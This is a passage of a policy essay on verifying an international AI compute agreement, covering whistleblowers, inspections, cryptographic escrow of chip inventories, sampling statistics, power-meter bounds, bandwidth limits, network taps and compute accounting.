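Small sites may be nearly invisible from above, but they still need people to install, repair and use the chips. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies among their six main layers of verification, and list satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews soon, without new technology. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers would be, since a whistleblower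 programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie.

The chance that someone reports a secret site depends heavily on how many people know about it and how likely each is to report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Nobody knows which rate is realistic, and it would surely differ between a start-up in California and a military unit. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a government can choose staff who are all loyal or all afraid.

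Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection and secure ways to report for whistleblowers. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million after a settlement of $415 million. This is good evidence that large rewards can persuade people to give information about a company, but those three were reporting to their own government. An engineer who told a rival power about a secret data centre would normally risk prison for espionage. An agreement would have to make such reports legal in every member state, and the engineer would have to believe that their government would honour it.

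A state might also prevent its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing staff in person at regular intervals, so that nobody has to make the first approach. If everyone attends, the interview doesn't single out the person who talks. But inspectors can interview only people they know about, and the staff of an undeclared site are unlikely to be on any list the inspectors receive. The most useful interviews may be with people at declared companies who have lost colleagues to an unexplained project or sold equipment to an unfamiliar customer.

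People are the most important source of evidence when the missing chips are spread across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines training runs split among sites too small to register under its proposed treaty. MIRI estimates that such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. It argues that no government could be sure all these people would stay silent, so the operation would very probably be discovered. This argument is persuasive for a run of that size, but less so for one that needs only a few dozen sites. It also relies on the parties having already located a very large share of existing chips, which is what they would be disputing when the agreement starts.

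A report from a whistleblower or a spy is rarely enough to accuse a government in public. Intelligence is particularly hard to use, because a state that reveals how it found a site may lose the source. A challenge inspection avoids this problem because the accuser only has to name the site, and inspectors then go there at short notice to check it.

Challenge inspections are a poor way to search without such leads. If a world with 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts contained 10 secret ones, inspectors who visited 300 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one secret site. This assumes the secret sites are among the buildings they choose from. Random visits still help deter violations at declared sites, but finding undeclared ones depends almost entirely on inspectors being told where to look, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found in the 1990s.

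*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the company submit an inventory, a map of the racks and shipping records in advance, so that inspectors can compare them with the chips and serial numbers on site. Inspectors would also check the identity of everyone who accompanies them, because in one case a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. At an undeclared site, inspectors would have no such records, so they would first have to establish what the building is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

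### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, writing in AI Frontiers, propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work permanently on site at the other country's leading AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They could see almost everything, but their access would be read-only, so they could not operate any systems. They could use AI systems to search this material for possible violations.

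Much of this is technically easy, since companies already log their experiments and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests full-time auditors for selected AI organisations and cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors full time at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors, however, work for the plant's own government, not a rival one.

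Whole-lab inspection would be a strong check on the companies it covers. If one of them used an undeclared cluster, inspectors might notice engineers working on unlogged jobs, invoices for unknown equipment or a new model with no training record. The proposal does much less to reveal a separate project run by a ministry or an army with its own staff. To find such projects, Choussat and Khoja rely mainly on their supplier audits. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that the satellite images and electricity data meant to back up the audits are fairly reliable for large sites in plain view but unreliable for smaller or hidden ones.

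### Transparency and espionage

The usual political objection is that such inspectors would also be spies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly for this reason. A state must reveal enough for its rival to judge whether it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* and says the trade-off is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

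In many data centres, the same cluster may train commercial models, serve customers and analyse intelligence. An inspector checking only a training limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for military work. Companies can be as wary of inspectors as the Soviet government was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

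Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable". Inspectors should learn whether the state is complying and as little else as possible, and the state should be able to verify what they collected, kept and passed on. He would not accept a mere promise by inspectors to ignore everything else. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work for large clusters against a hostile state. Even a series of narrow answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements.

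Whole-lab inspection almost inevitably fails this test, because inspectors would read the secrets to look for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes one compromise, in which an AI system would read the code and documents and report only possible violations to the human inspectors. But the inspectors would need to know that the system had seen everything relevant, and both sides would need to trust that nobody had tricked or tampered with it.

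Choussat and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that inspections would change little, because the secrets already leak. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. States can bribe or coerce insiders and break into computers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* supports part of this. It describes a report that found neither laboratories nor data centres secure enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights.

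This reply is fairly convincing about research ideas, which are difficult to keep inside a company for long. But a state that could steal from a laboratory has not necessarily taken everything, and theft takes time and may yield only fragments, whereas inspectors with read-only access would get a complete and current copy. The side that is ahead would also lose more, which in late 2026 would make the proposal harder to accept in Washington than in Beijing. The reply also does not cover military sites, which are much better protected than AI companies' message boards.

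Searching for undeclared sites requires much less of this access than supervising research does. Satellite imaging requires no permission, and interviewers can ask about unexplained colleagues or customers without asking how anyone trains a model. In a challenge inspection, inspectors can check whether a building contains AI chips, and roughly how many, without reading any data on them. A government that refused whole-lab inspection could still accept these measures, though it would reveal the location and purpose of whatever else it keeps in the buildings its rival chose to visit.

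## Testing a declaration that nobody yet trusts

A rival can test a declaration against satellite images, sales records and informants' reports, but only if the declaration doesn't change in the meantime. A *provisional declaration* is a list that binds the party submitting it before the other side accepts it as true, so that party cannot quietly add a data centre after inspectors have found it. The other side concedes nothing by receiving the list, and both sides can begin steps that don't depend on knowing the total inventory, such as a halt to new chips.

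Once a country has committed to a list of its chips, later discoveries are evidence of whether the list is complete, because the country wrote it without knowing what its rival would find. Suppose the country left a tenth of its chips off the list. A chip that an inspector finds at random would still have a 90 per cent chance of being listed, so one match means little. Thirty matches in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. If the country could edit the list after each discovery, even thirty matches would not be evidence that the list was complete.

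### Committing to a list without showing it

A government may refuse to hand over such a list because it would also tell an enemy what to bomb. American negotiators faced this problem when they wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed that North Korea commit to the complete list at once but reveal it in stages. In an earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe looked for ways to encourage early steps by states reluctant to make baseline declarations of their warheads.

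The method uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but even a small change to the text produces a very different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. With four sites, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each site, giving its location and contents, and adds a long secret random number to each. It hashes the entries to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
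2. It hashes these in pairs, so that a = hash(h₁, h₂) and b = hash(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes the two results together to get a single *root*, hash(a, b), and publishes only that.
4. When the two sides agree to inspect site 4, the state reveals the entry for that site and its secret number, together with h₃ and a.
5. The inspectors calculate h₄, then b, then the root. If their root matches the published one, the entry was on the original list.
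6. They visit the site and compare it with the entry. They still know nothing about the other three.

The secret number prevents a rival from confirming a guess about an entry by hashing the guess and looking for a match. Each entry also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. The state can divide an entry into layers, revealing a site's location first and the number of warheads there just before an inspection.

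To change the list without detection, the state would need two different texts with the same hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make. Older hash functions have proved weaker. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a former standard. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them remains secure. Each side could nominate a function it trusts. The state could also make a new commitment at regular intervals and include the hash of the previous one, which would bind it to its whole history of declarations.

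The escrow can also help check whether a declaration is complete. Philippe and colleagues divide a map of North Korea into 151,200 squares of about one square mile and give each square its own entry. They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so most entries would record an empty square. If the United States suspected a square, North Korea could open only that entry. Inspectors could later visit any site it listed, but if it recorded an empty square, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

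A state can seal a false list as easily as a true one, so the value of the escrow depends on the inspections that follow. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sites at random would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to decide the order itself. Letting it do so would be a serious concession, because a state that left its false entries until last could pass inspections for years.

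### Sealing a list of chips

AI researchers have mostly applied this idea to records of what chips do. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose attaching devices to a data centre's cables to hash everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that developers report hashes of their training records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cryptographic escrow among general concepts and cites Philippe and colleagues, but does not work out how to apply it to an inventory of chips.

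Extending the method to an inventory would be technically simple. A state could seal one list of sites and another of chips, with each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. A rectangle around mainland China would contain about eight million squares of the kind used for North Korea. A list of two million chips would need 21 layers of hashing, so the state could prove that one chip was on it with 21 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

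The secret numbers would be essential because chipmakers know the serial numbers. If China sealed the serial numbers without them, Nvidia could give the US government the serial number of every chip it had sold, and analysts could hash each one to see which chips China had declared. The declared list would also need an entry for every serial number the makers have issued, including those the state doesn't hold. Otherwise the state could prove that a chip was on the list but not that it was absent. There might be tens of millions of entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

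The seal would protect little information about large commercial data centres, since outsiders already map many of them. It would help more at military sites and for companies that don't want competitors to know what they own. But a sealed data centre, like a closed segment in UNIDIR's deferred verification, can keep training models until inspectors enter.

A percentage cut also requires a declared total from the start. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. A state might use one to prove that its sealed entries add up to 2,000,000 chips, but inspectors would still have to check whether the entries were true.

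### Checking entries at random

An entry is false if the chip it describes does not exist, does not work or is somewhere else. In Shavit's proposal, the inspector names a serial number from the list and the owner produces the chip. The number is often burned into the chip, and the inspector can read it physically and electronically. If it matches, the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it.

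Inspectors don't need to check every entry. If a share f of the entries is false, a single random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a true one. The probability that n independent checks all do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of entries are false, 59 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The table gives the number of checks needed for other cases.

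| False share | False entries on a list of 2,000,000 | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks inspectors need hardly depends on the length of the list. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, inspectors need 59 checks to detect this whether the list has two million entries or twenty million, though 5 per cent of the longer list is a million chips.

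Baker made a similar calculation with a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion chips worldwide. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if it required 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it required 10,000. If there were 20 million chips, about 4,600 checks would give the same chance of detecting 10,000 false entries. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so five inspectors could do those 4,600 checks in a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also concludes that random audits would probably suffice, because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

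These figures assume that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole list and recognise every false entry. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 equally large sites are entirely fictitious. Inspectors who check 59 chips from the whole list have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If they save on travel by visiting three random sites and checking 20 chips at each, their chance is only 14 per cent. Inspectors may also mistake dummies for real chips. In one alleged case, dummy servers carried stickers peeled from the real machines. If inspectors recognise a false entry only half the time, checking 59 chips from the whole list gives them a 78 per cent chance of detecting one.

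The owner must also be unable to prepare for the check. Inspectors should choose which entries to check after the party has committed to the list, and reach the chips before anyone can bring replacements from elsewhere. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so an operator can't always claim that the requested chip has just left.

The mathematics does not determine whether 95 per cent is the right standard. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the numbers over which governments disagreed in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings. A government concerned about as few as 2,000 false entries, rather than 20,000, needs about ten times as many checks.

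Random checks test only whether the listed entries are correct. If a country lists 2,000,000 real chips and hides another 500,000, every check will pass, because inspectors draw their samples only from the list. Shavit says that the verifier must also know that there are no secret stockpiles, and admits that governments may be unable to locate some of the chips already sold.

### Tagging chips

To test whether the declaration is complete, inspectors have to start with chips and check whether they are on the list. One way is a *tagging rule*, which requires every declared chip to have a tag by a fixed date. Any untagged chip found after that date is a violation, wherever it is. Philippe and colleagues propose tagging items during inspections, and cite a 1989 paper by Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin on using tags to monitor numerical limits.

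Tags are particularly useful under a fixed ceiling. If a treaty allows a country 1,500,000 chips, inspectors can issue exactly that many tags. Anyone who later finds an untagged chip knows, without counting the others, that the country has broken the rule.

The tag has to be hard to copy or move, or the owner could transfer it from a dead chip to an undeclared working one. Stickers are too weak. A burned-in serial number is better, but a party might still give two chips the same number, so inspectors would sometimes need to check several sites at once.

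At declared data centres, Baker would have inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers on a sample of them. They would also search rooms supposed to contain no chips, compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out before the inspectors reached them. This should work well against a company that hides extra chips among its declared ones.

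The rule depends on someone coming across an untagged chip away from declared sites. Suppose a country has 200,000 untagged chips, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of turning up at a repair shop, a customs post or a second-hand dealer. The chance that at least one turns up within a year is about 86 per cent. But if the army keeps all 200,000 in one guarded building, repairs them there and never sells any, the chance that one turns up at any of those places is zero.

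### Matching discovered chips against the list

Chips that turn up independently can also give an upper limit on the share missing from the list. Suppose analysts collect 300 serial numbers from repair shops and dealers, and the country proves that all 300 were on its sealed list. If a share m of its chips were missing from the list, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5 per cent when m is just under 1 per cent, so analysts can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the chips are missing. In general, when all n chips found are on the list, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n.

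If the country listed 2,000,000 chips, a missing share of 1 per cent would mean about 20,000 hidden chips. This limit is much tighter than those from production and sales records, which can leave hundreds of thousands of chips in doubt. But it holds only if hidden chips are as likely to be found as listed ones, and their owners will try to make them harder to find. The following table shows how quickly the result weakens.

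| Chance that a hidden chip turns up, compared with a listed one | Upper limit on hidden chips after 300 matches |
|---|---|
| The same | 20,000 |
| One tenth | 200,000 |
| One hundredth | 2,000,000 |
| Zero | None |

Collecting more serial numbers from the same places does not solve this. With 3,000 matches instead of 300, the first three limits would be ten times lower, but there would still be no limit on chips that never reach a repair shop or a dealer. Automated sources can have the same gap. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, checks that estimate a chip's location from signal delays reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses.

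Analysts could roughly estimate the relative chance from smuggling cases. If investigators uncovered 5,000 smuggled chips, for example, analysts could check how many had already appeared in repair or resale records. The estimate would probably still make hidden chips look easier to find than they are, since investigators would have caught the more careless smugglers.

A government could apply the same test to sites, using data centres its intelligence agencies already know about. It would seal its list before the declaration arrived, so that it could later prove it had not chosen the sites after seeing the declaration. If all 40 sites it knew of were in the declaration, it could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 7 per cent of sites were missing. Again, this applies only to the kinds of site its agencies can find. The test would also reveal some of what the agencies know, because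 the other side would have to open those 40 entries.

### Estimating the total from two searches

*Capture-recapture*, a method ecologists often use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, could also estimate how many chips a country has without using its declaration. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. They later catch a second batch and check what share of it is marked.

As an invented example, suppose analysts trace 40,000 chips through resellers' invoices and 30,000 through repair records, and 600 serial numbers appear in both sets. The invoices therefore covered 600 of the 30,000 repaired chips, or 2 per cent. If they covered the same share of all chips, then 40,000 is 2 per cent of the total:

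40,000 × 30,000 / 600 = 2,000,000.

Allowing for chance variation in the overlap, the estimate ranges from roughly 1.85 to 2.18 million chips. If the country had declared only 1.5 million, it would have to explain why its figure was so far below that range.

The calculation requires the two searches to be independent and every chip to have a similar chance of appearing in each. Suppose the country really has 2,000,000 chips, but 500,000 of them are military chips that appear in neither set of records. The two searches now cover only the other 1,500,000, and with the same number of chips in each set, the expected overlap is 800 rather than 600. The estimate is

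40,000 × 30,000 / 800 = 1,500,000.

If the country declared 1,500,000 chips, the estimate would match the false declaration exactly, and analysts might mistake this for strong confirmation.

The estimate can also be too high, making an honest country appear to be hiding chips. Suppose some companies mostly buy from resellers but do their own repairs, while others mostly buy directly from the manufacturer but use independent workshops. Few chips would then appear in both sets of records, and the small overlap would inflate the estimate. Analysts could reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of company, but they can't make one for a group that never appears in the records.

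### Allowing corrections

Even honest parties will find mistakes in their lists, especially if companies rent chips abroad or own some that the government didn't know about. If a treaty treats every correction as an admission of cheating, officials who discover a forgotten cluster will be tempted to say nothing. An *amnesty* would let parties correct their lists without punishment for a limited period, such as the first 180 days.

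The treaty would need to distinguish a voluntary correction from one made because discovery was imminent. Iran sent the IAEA a letter disclosing its secret enrichment plant at Fordow shortly before Western governments announced the plant's existence, and Baker cites a report that Iran did so only after learning that Western intelligence had found it. A simple rule would grant amnesty only if the correction arrives before inspectors ask about the site, but Iran's letter might have satisfied it. If the rival had sealed its own list of suspected sites, it could at least prove that it had known about the plant before the correction arrived.

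Whether newly reported chips raise a country's baseline also matters. If a country facing a 25 per cent cut reports another 100,000 chips and its baseline rises by the same number, it may keep 75,000 more than before. If its allowance stays the same, it has to give up 100,000 more chips than if it had not reported them.

The more generous rule makes sense during the amnesty, provided that inspectors see the extra chips before anyone raises the baseline. Once the amnesty ends, the allowance should stay fixed. Extending the amnesty repeatedly would defeat its purpose, because a party could keep its chips hidden unless its rival came close to finding them.

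### Telling a mistake from a false declaration

An inventory of two million chips will contain errors even if everyone is honest. Suppose inspectors check 300 random entries and find 3 false ones. The best estimate is that 1 per cent of the list is false, but at 95 per cent confidence the share could be as high as 2.6 per cent, or 52,000 entries. Inspectors would then need to find out why the three entries were false. A mistyped serial number or a chip in the next building is probably a clerical error. If all three chips were listed in the same building and nobody can find them, the inspectors should check that whole building.

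When inspectors find more errors, they can also check whether the errors tend to favour the party that made the declaration. Suppose 30 out of 40 do. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the party, 30 or more would help it about once in 900 cases. But people forget things more often than they invent them, so an honest list may contain mostly favourable errors under a ceiling, where omissions help the party. A surplus of favourable errors is more suspicious under a percentage cut, where the party benefits from listing chips that don't exist.

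The party's explanation may be more revealing than the error, because inspectors can compare it with records held by others. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation shielding in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Iran denied any activity at a suspected site during a particular period, but commercial satellite images indicated otherwise. For chips, inspectors could ask for the invoice, the delivery record and the name of the last registered holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making that holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give companies a strong reason to keep accurate records.

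Some parties will refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. The other side could then respond without first proving intent, though the refusal would not prove how many chips are missing.

Whether a cluster was left off the declaration deliberately or by mistake should affect the penalty more than the immediate response. A forgotten cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days, just as a hidden one can. Inspectors should therefore register and monitor an undeclared cluster as soon as they find it, even if the two governments are still arguing about why it was missing.

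## Verifying that known chips have stopped training or been retired

Once a cluster is on the register, inspectors know where its chips are but must still find out what the chips are doing. An owner who claims to have stopped forbidden training may have switched the chips off, kept them for inference, continued training smaller models that the agreement allows, or destroyed them. The restart times in the table are rough estimates.

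| State of the chips | What inspectors can observe | How soon the owner could resume forbidden training | Do inspectors need the national total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Sealed circuit breakers and a power meter near zero | Hours or days | No |
| Running inference only | Traffic between racks, and samples of the work | Minutes, or weeks if inspectors have removed the fast cables | Not for these chips, but hidden chips elsewhere could do the missing part of the training |
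| Training below the threshold | Records of each run and of every chip-hour | At once, by letting a legal run continue | Partly, because a run could combine these chips with unlisted ones |
| Destroyed | The shredding of chips that worked | Never with these chips, only with replacements | No |

### Seals, cameras and shredders

The simplest tools include data centre visits, chip counts and cameras. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start using these immediately, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. At a closed site, they could also switch off and seal the circuit breakers that feed the servers, then return unannounced to check the seals. This works for any chip, old or new, and reveals nothing about anyone's code.

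A seal shows that someone has tampered with equipment, but it does not prevent the tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this tamper-evident standard, which the IAEA also uses, suits AI better than trying to find tamper-proof equipment. That is probably right, since a state with enough time can get past almost any lock. But the warning has to come early enough for the other government to act on it. An owner who switched 10,000 H100s back on could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days, perhaps before that government had decided how to respond. Inspectors could slow a restart by removing the network cables or power supplies and storing them elsewhere.

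Destruction is also possible today. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. Inspectors read the serial number burned into each chip and match it with the register.
2. They run a short calculation on a random sample, to check that the chips work at their declared speed.
3. They watch staff shred the processors together with their memory, and keep every chip on camera between the test and the shredder so that nobody can swap it.
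4. They mark the serial numbers as destroyed, so a chip that later turns up with one of them is evidence of cheating.

The main problem with shredding chips is the cost. At about $30,000 per H100, shredding 500,000 of them would destroy some $15 billion of hardware. A government that doubts the agreement will last is likely to prefer storing its chips in a sealed building.

### Power meters and the energy bound

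Chips cannot calculate without electricity, so a meter sets an upper limit on how much training a site could have done:

computing done ≤ energy used × best possible FLOP per joule

A joule is one watt for one second, and a megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules. The limit holds no matter how many chips are in the building, so inspectors can use it without counting them.

An H100 draws 700 watts, according to SemiAnalysis, and at its peak rate does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. That is about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs at least 7 × 10¹¹ joules, or roughly 200 megawatt-hours. Lower precision reduces the energy needed. Signal65's *Executive Summary Dell PowerEdge XE9680 H200 Cluster with Dell 400GbE Networking* (2025) lists 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers for the H200, a chip of the same generation and power.

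Real training uses much more energy. SemiAnalysis reports that developers achieve about 40 per cent of the peak rate at 16-bit precision. It also reports that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and networking.

| Assumption | Energy for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Peak rate, 16-bit, the chips' own power only | 200 MWh |
| Peak rate, 8-bit, the chips' own power only | 100 MWh |
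| 40% of peak, 16-bit, the whole cluster's power | 1,000 MWh |

Inspectors who want a safe limit have to use the lowest figure and base it on the most efficient chip that could be in the building, not the chip the owner declared. The calculations below use 100 megawatt-hours, which assumes that no chip in the building is newer than an H200.

Suppose the lights, pumps and alarms at a closed site use 50 kilowatts, or about 36 megawatt-hours a month. For nearly three months, the site's total use stays below the 100 megawatt-hours that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need at minimum, so inspectors can rule out a completed run of that size from the meter alone. After that, they have to rely on the seals as well. A working 10-megawatt site uses 100 megawatt-hours in ten hours, so inspectors can rule out almost nothing there from this minimum.

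With a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, the same working site could run at full power for more than a year before using the 100,000 megawatt-hours that a run of that size requires. Until then, nobody would need to look at its chips or code. If newer chips did five times as much work per joule, this period would shrink to under three months. Inspectors would also have to add up the readings from sites that could share a run, and make sure that no generator or second cable bypassed the meters. Since nearly all the electricity becomes heat, they could compare the meter readings with the heat leaving through the cooling system.

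Inferring *what* a chip is doing from its power use is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has used signals such as power, network traffic and memory use to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises training as something else. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. Even a 5 per cent rate would produce 50 false alarms a day at a data centre running 1,000 honest jobs daily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that such classification will be difficult against a state, though temporary access to the owner's code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples.

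### Limiting what chips can send each other

In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange *gradients*, the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights. Text inference involves far less traffic, because a rack of chips mostly receives questions and sends back answers. Inspectors could use this difference to obstruct training while leaving services running. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the speed of the links between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second. Technicians could unplug those cables and leave connections of 100 megabytes a second, or install simple devices that limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. The essay predicts that governments could do either securely with a year's preparation.

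The lower limit should be enough for text. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month, and it had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents late that year. For a rack of 100, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. By October Google's figure had risen to more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 55 kilobytes a second per rack, which is still below the limit. A 10-gigabyte gradient would take 28 hours to leave the rack at that limit. A large training run needs thousands of these exchanges, and 1,000 alone would take more than three years.

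*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would require physical access and monitoring, but only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code. The owner could no longer use the chips for some legitimate purposes, such as generating video.

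The three-year figure overstates how secure the limit is. Researchers have published training methods that need about a thousandth of the usual communication, and others that compress the remaining communication about a hundredfold. There is little public evidence of how well these methods work for the largest models, but a state under a bandwidth limit would have a strong incentive to improve them.

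### Rerunning a sample of the work

A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. The owner declares which program the chips are running, inspectors choose samples at random, and a separate set of computers runs the program again on the same inputs. If the chips were answering customers' questions with the declared model, the answers should match.

Inspectors first need a record of inputs and outputs that the owner cannot alter. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, can provide one. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables entering and leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the facility. Optical taps inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and would probably have to copy only a sample of the traffic because there is so much of it. Stock exchanges already use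 similar devices, and optical splitters are sold commercially. Nobody has yet shown that the internal links would still work after a splitter diverts some of their light, or that factories could make enough secure taps in time. Copper cables inside the racks are harder to tap, and Cankaya expects at least a year's work before anyone could manufacture a device for them.

Each side will distrust the other's network tap, so the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues uses an optical splitter to give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The owner can then confirm that only hashes are leaving. The gateway also resets each packet's timing and rewrites its address fields, because an owner could hide messages in either. It contains no processor that both sides must trust. The gateway makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it does not prevent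 the work, and someone could still carry a disk out of the building unless guards and cameras cover the doors. It is still only a design, though according to the paper a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

An honest rerun of training may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can differ between chips and even between two runs on the same chip. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training systems optimised for speed. Its alternative compares gradients and tolerates the drift expected from different hardware. However, too wide a tolerance could let cheating go undetected, especially when inspectors compare only the start and end of a long stretch of training.

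Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation each check needs. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals measurements from each step of a training job, then uses them to decide which stretches to sample and repeat. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims for a record that inspectors can check with much less work than a full rerun, though the work still grows in proportion to the length of the run. If a check took 1 per cent of the original computation, checking a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 290 H100-days, which is feasible for a few suspicious runs but not for everything a large company does.

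Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, profiled the small group working on the technology. Amodo Design, one of the firms in the field, is building a pilot that combines network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment there. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should make them more credible than a developer's own demonstration.

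These projects are small, and nearly all the published work comes from outside China. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley and says mainland China has essentially no research community for treaty verification. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on the same equipment to check American data centres, and they are unlikely to accept devices that their own engineers have never tried to break.

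### Accounting for every chip-hour

Reruns can show that the declared work really happened. They do not show that the chips did nothing else. *Compute accounting*, the search for unexplained chip-hours, deals with this. The idea goes back to Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to show which declared training run each snapshot came from. Baker and colleagues extend the accounting to everything a known cluster does. In the version that uses external sensors, it works roughly as follows:

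1. The owner commits to a list of every job, with its code, its data and the chip-hours it used.
2. Inspectors choose jobs at random and rerun parts of them on physically secured chips, to check both the results and the time required.
3. They use power meters or other sensors to estimate how much computing the whole cluster did.
4. They subtract the work they can explain. What remains has to be too little for a violation.

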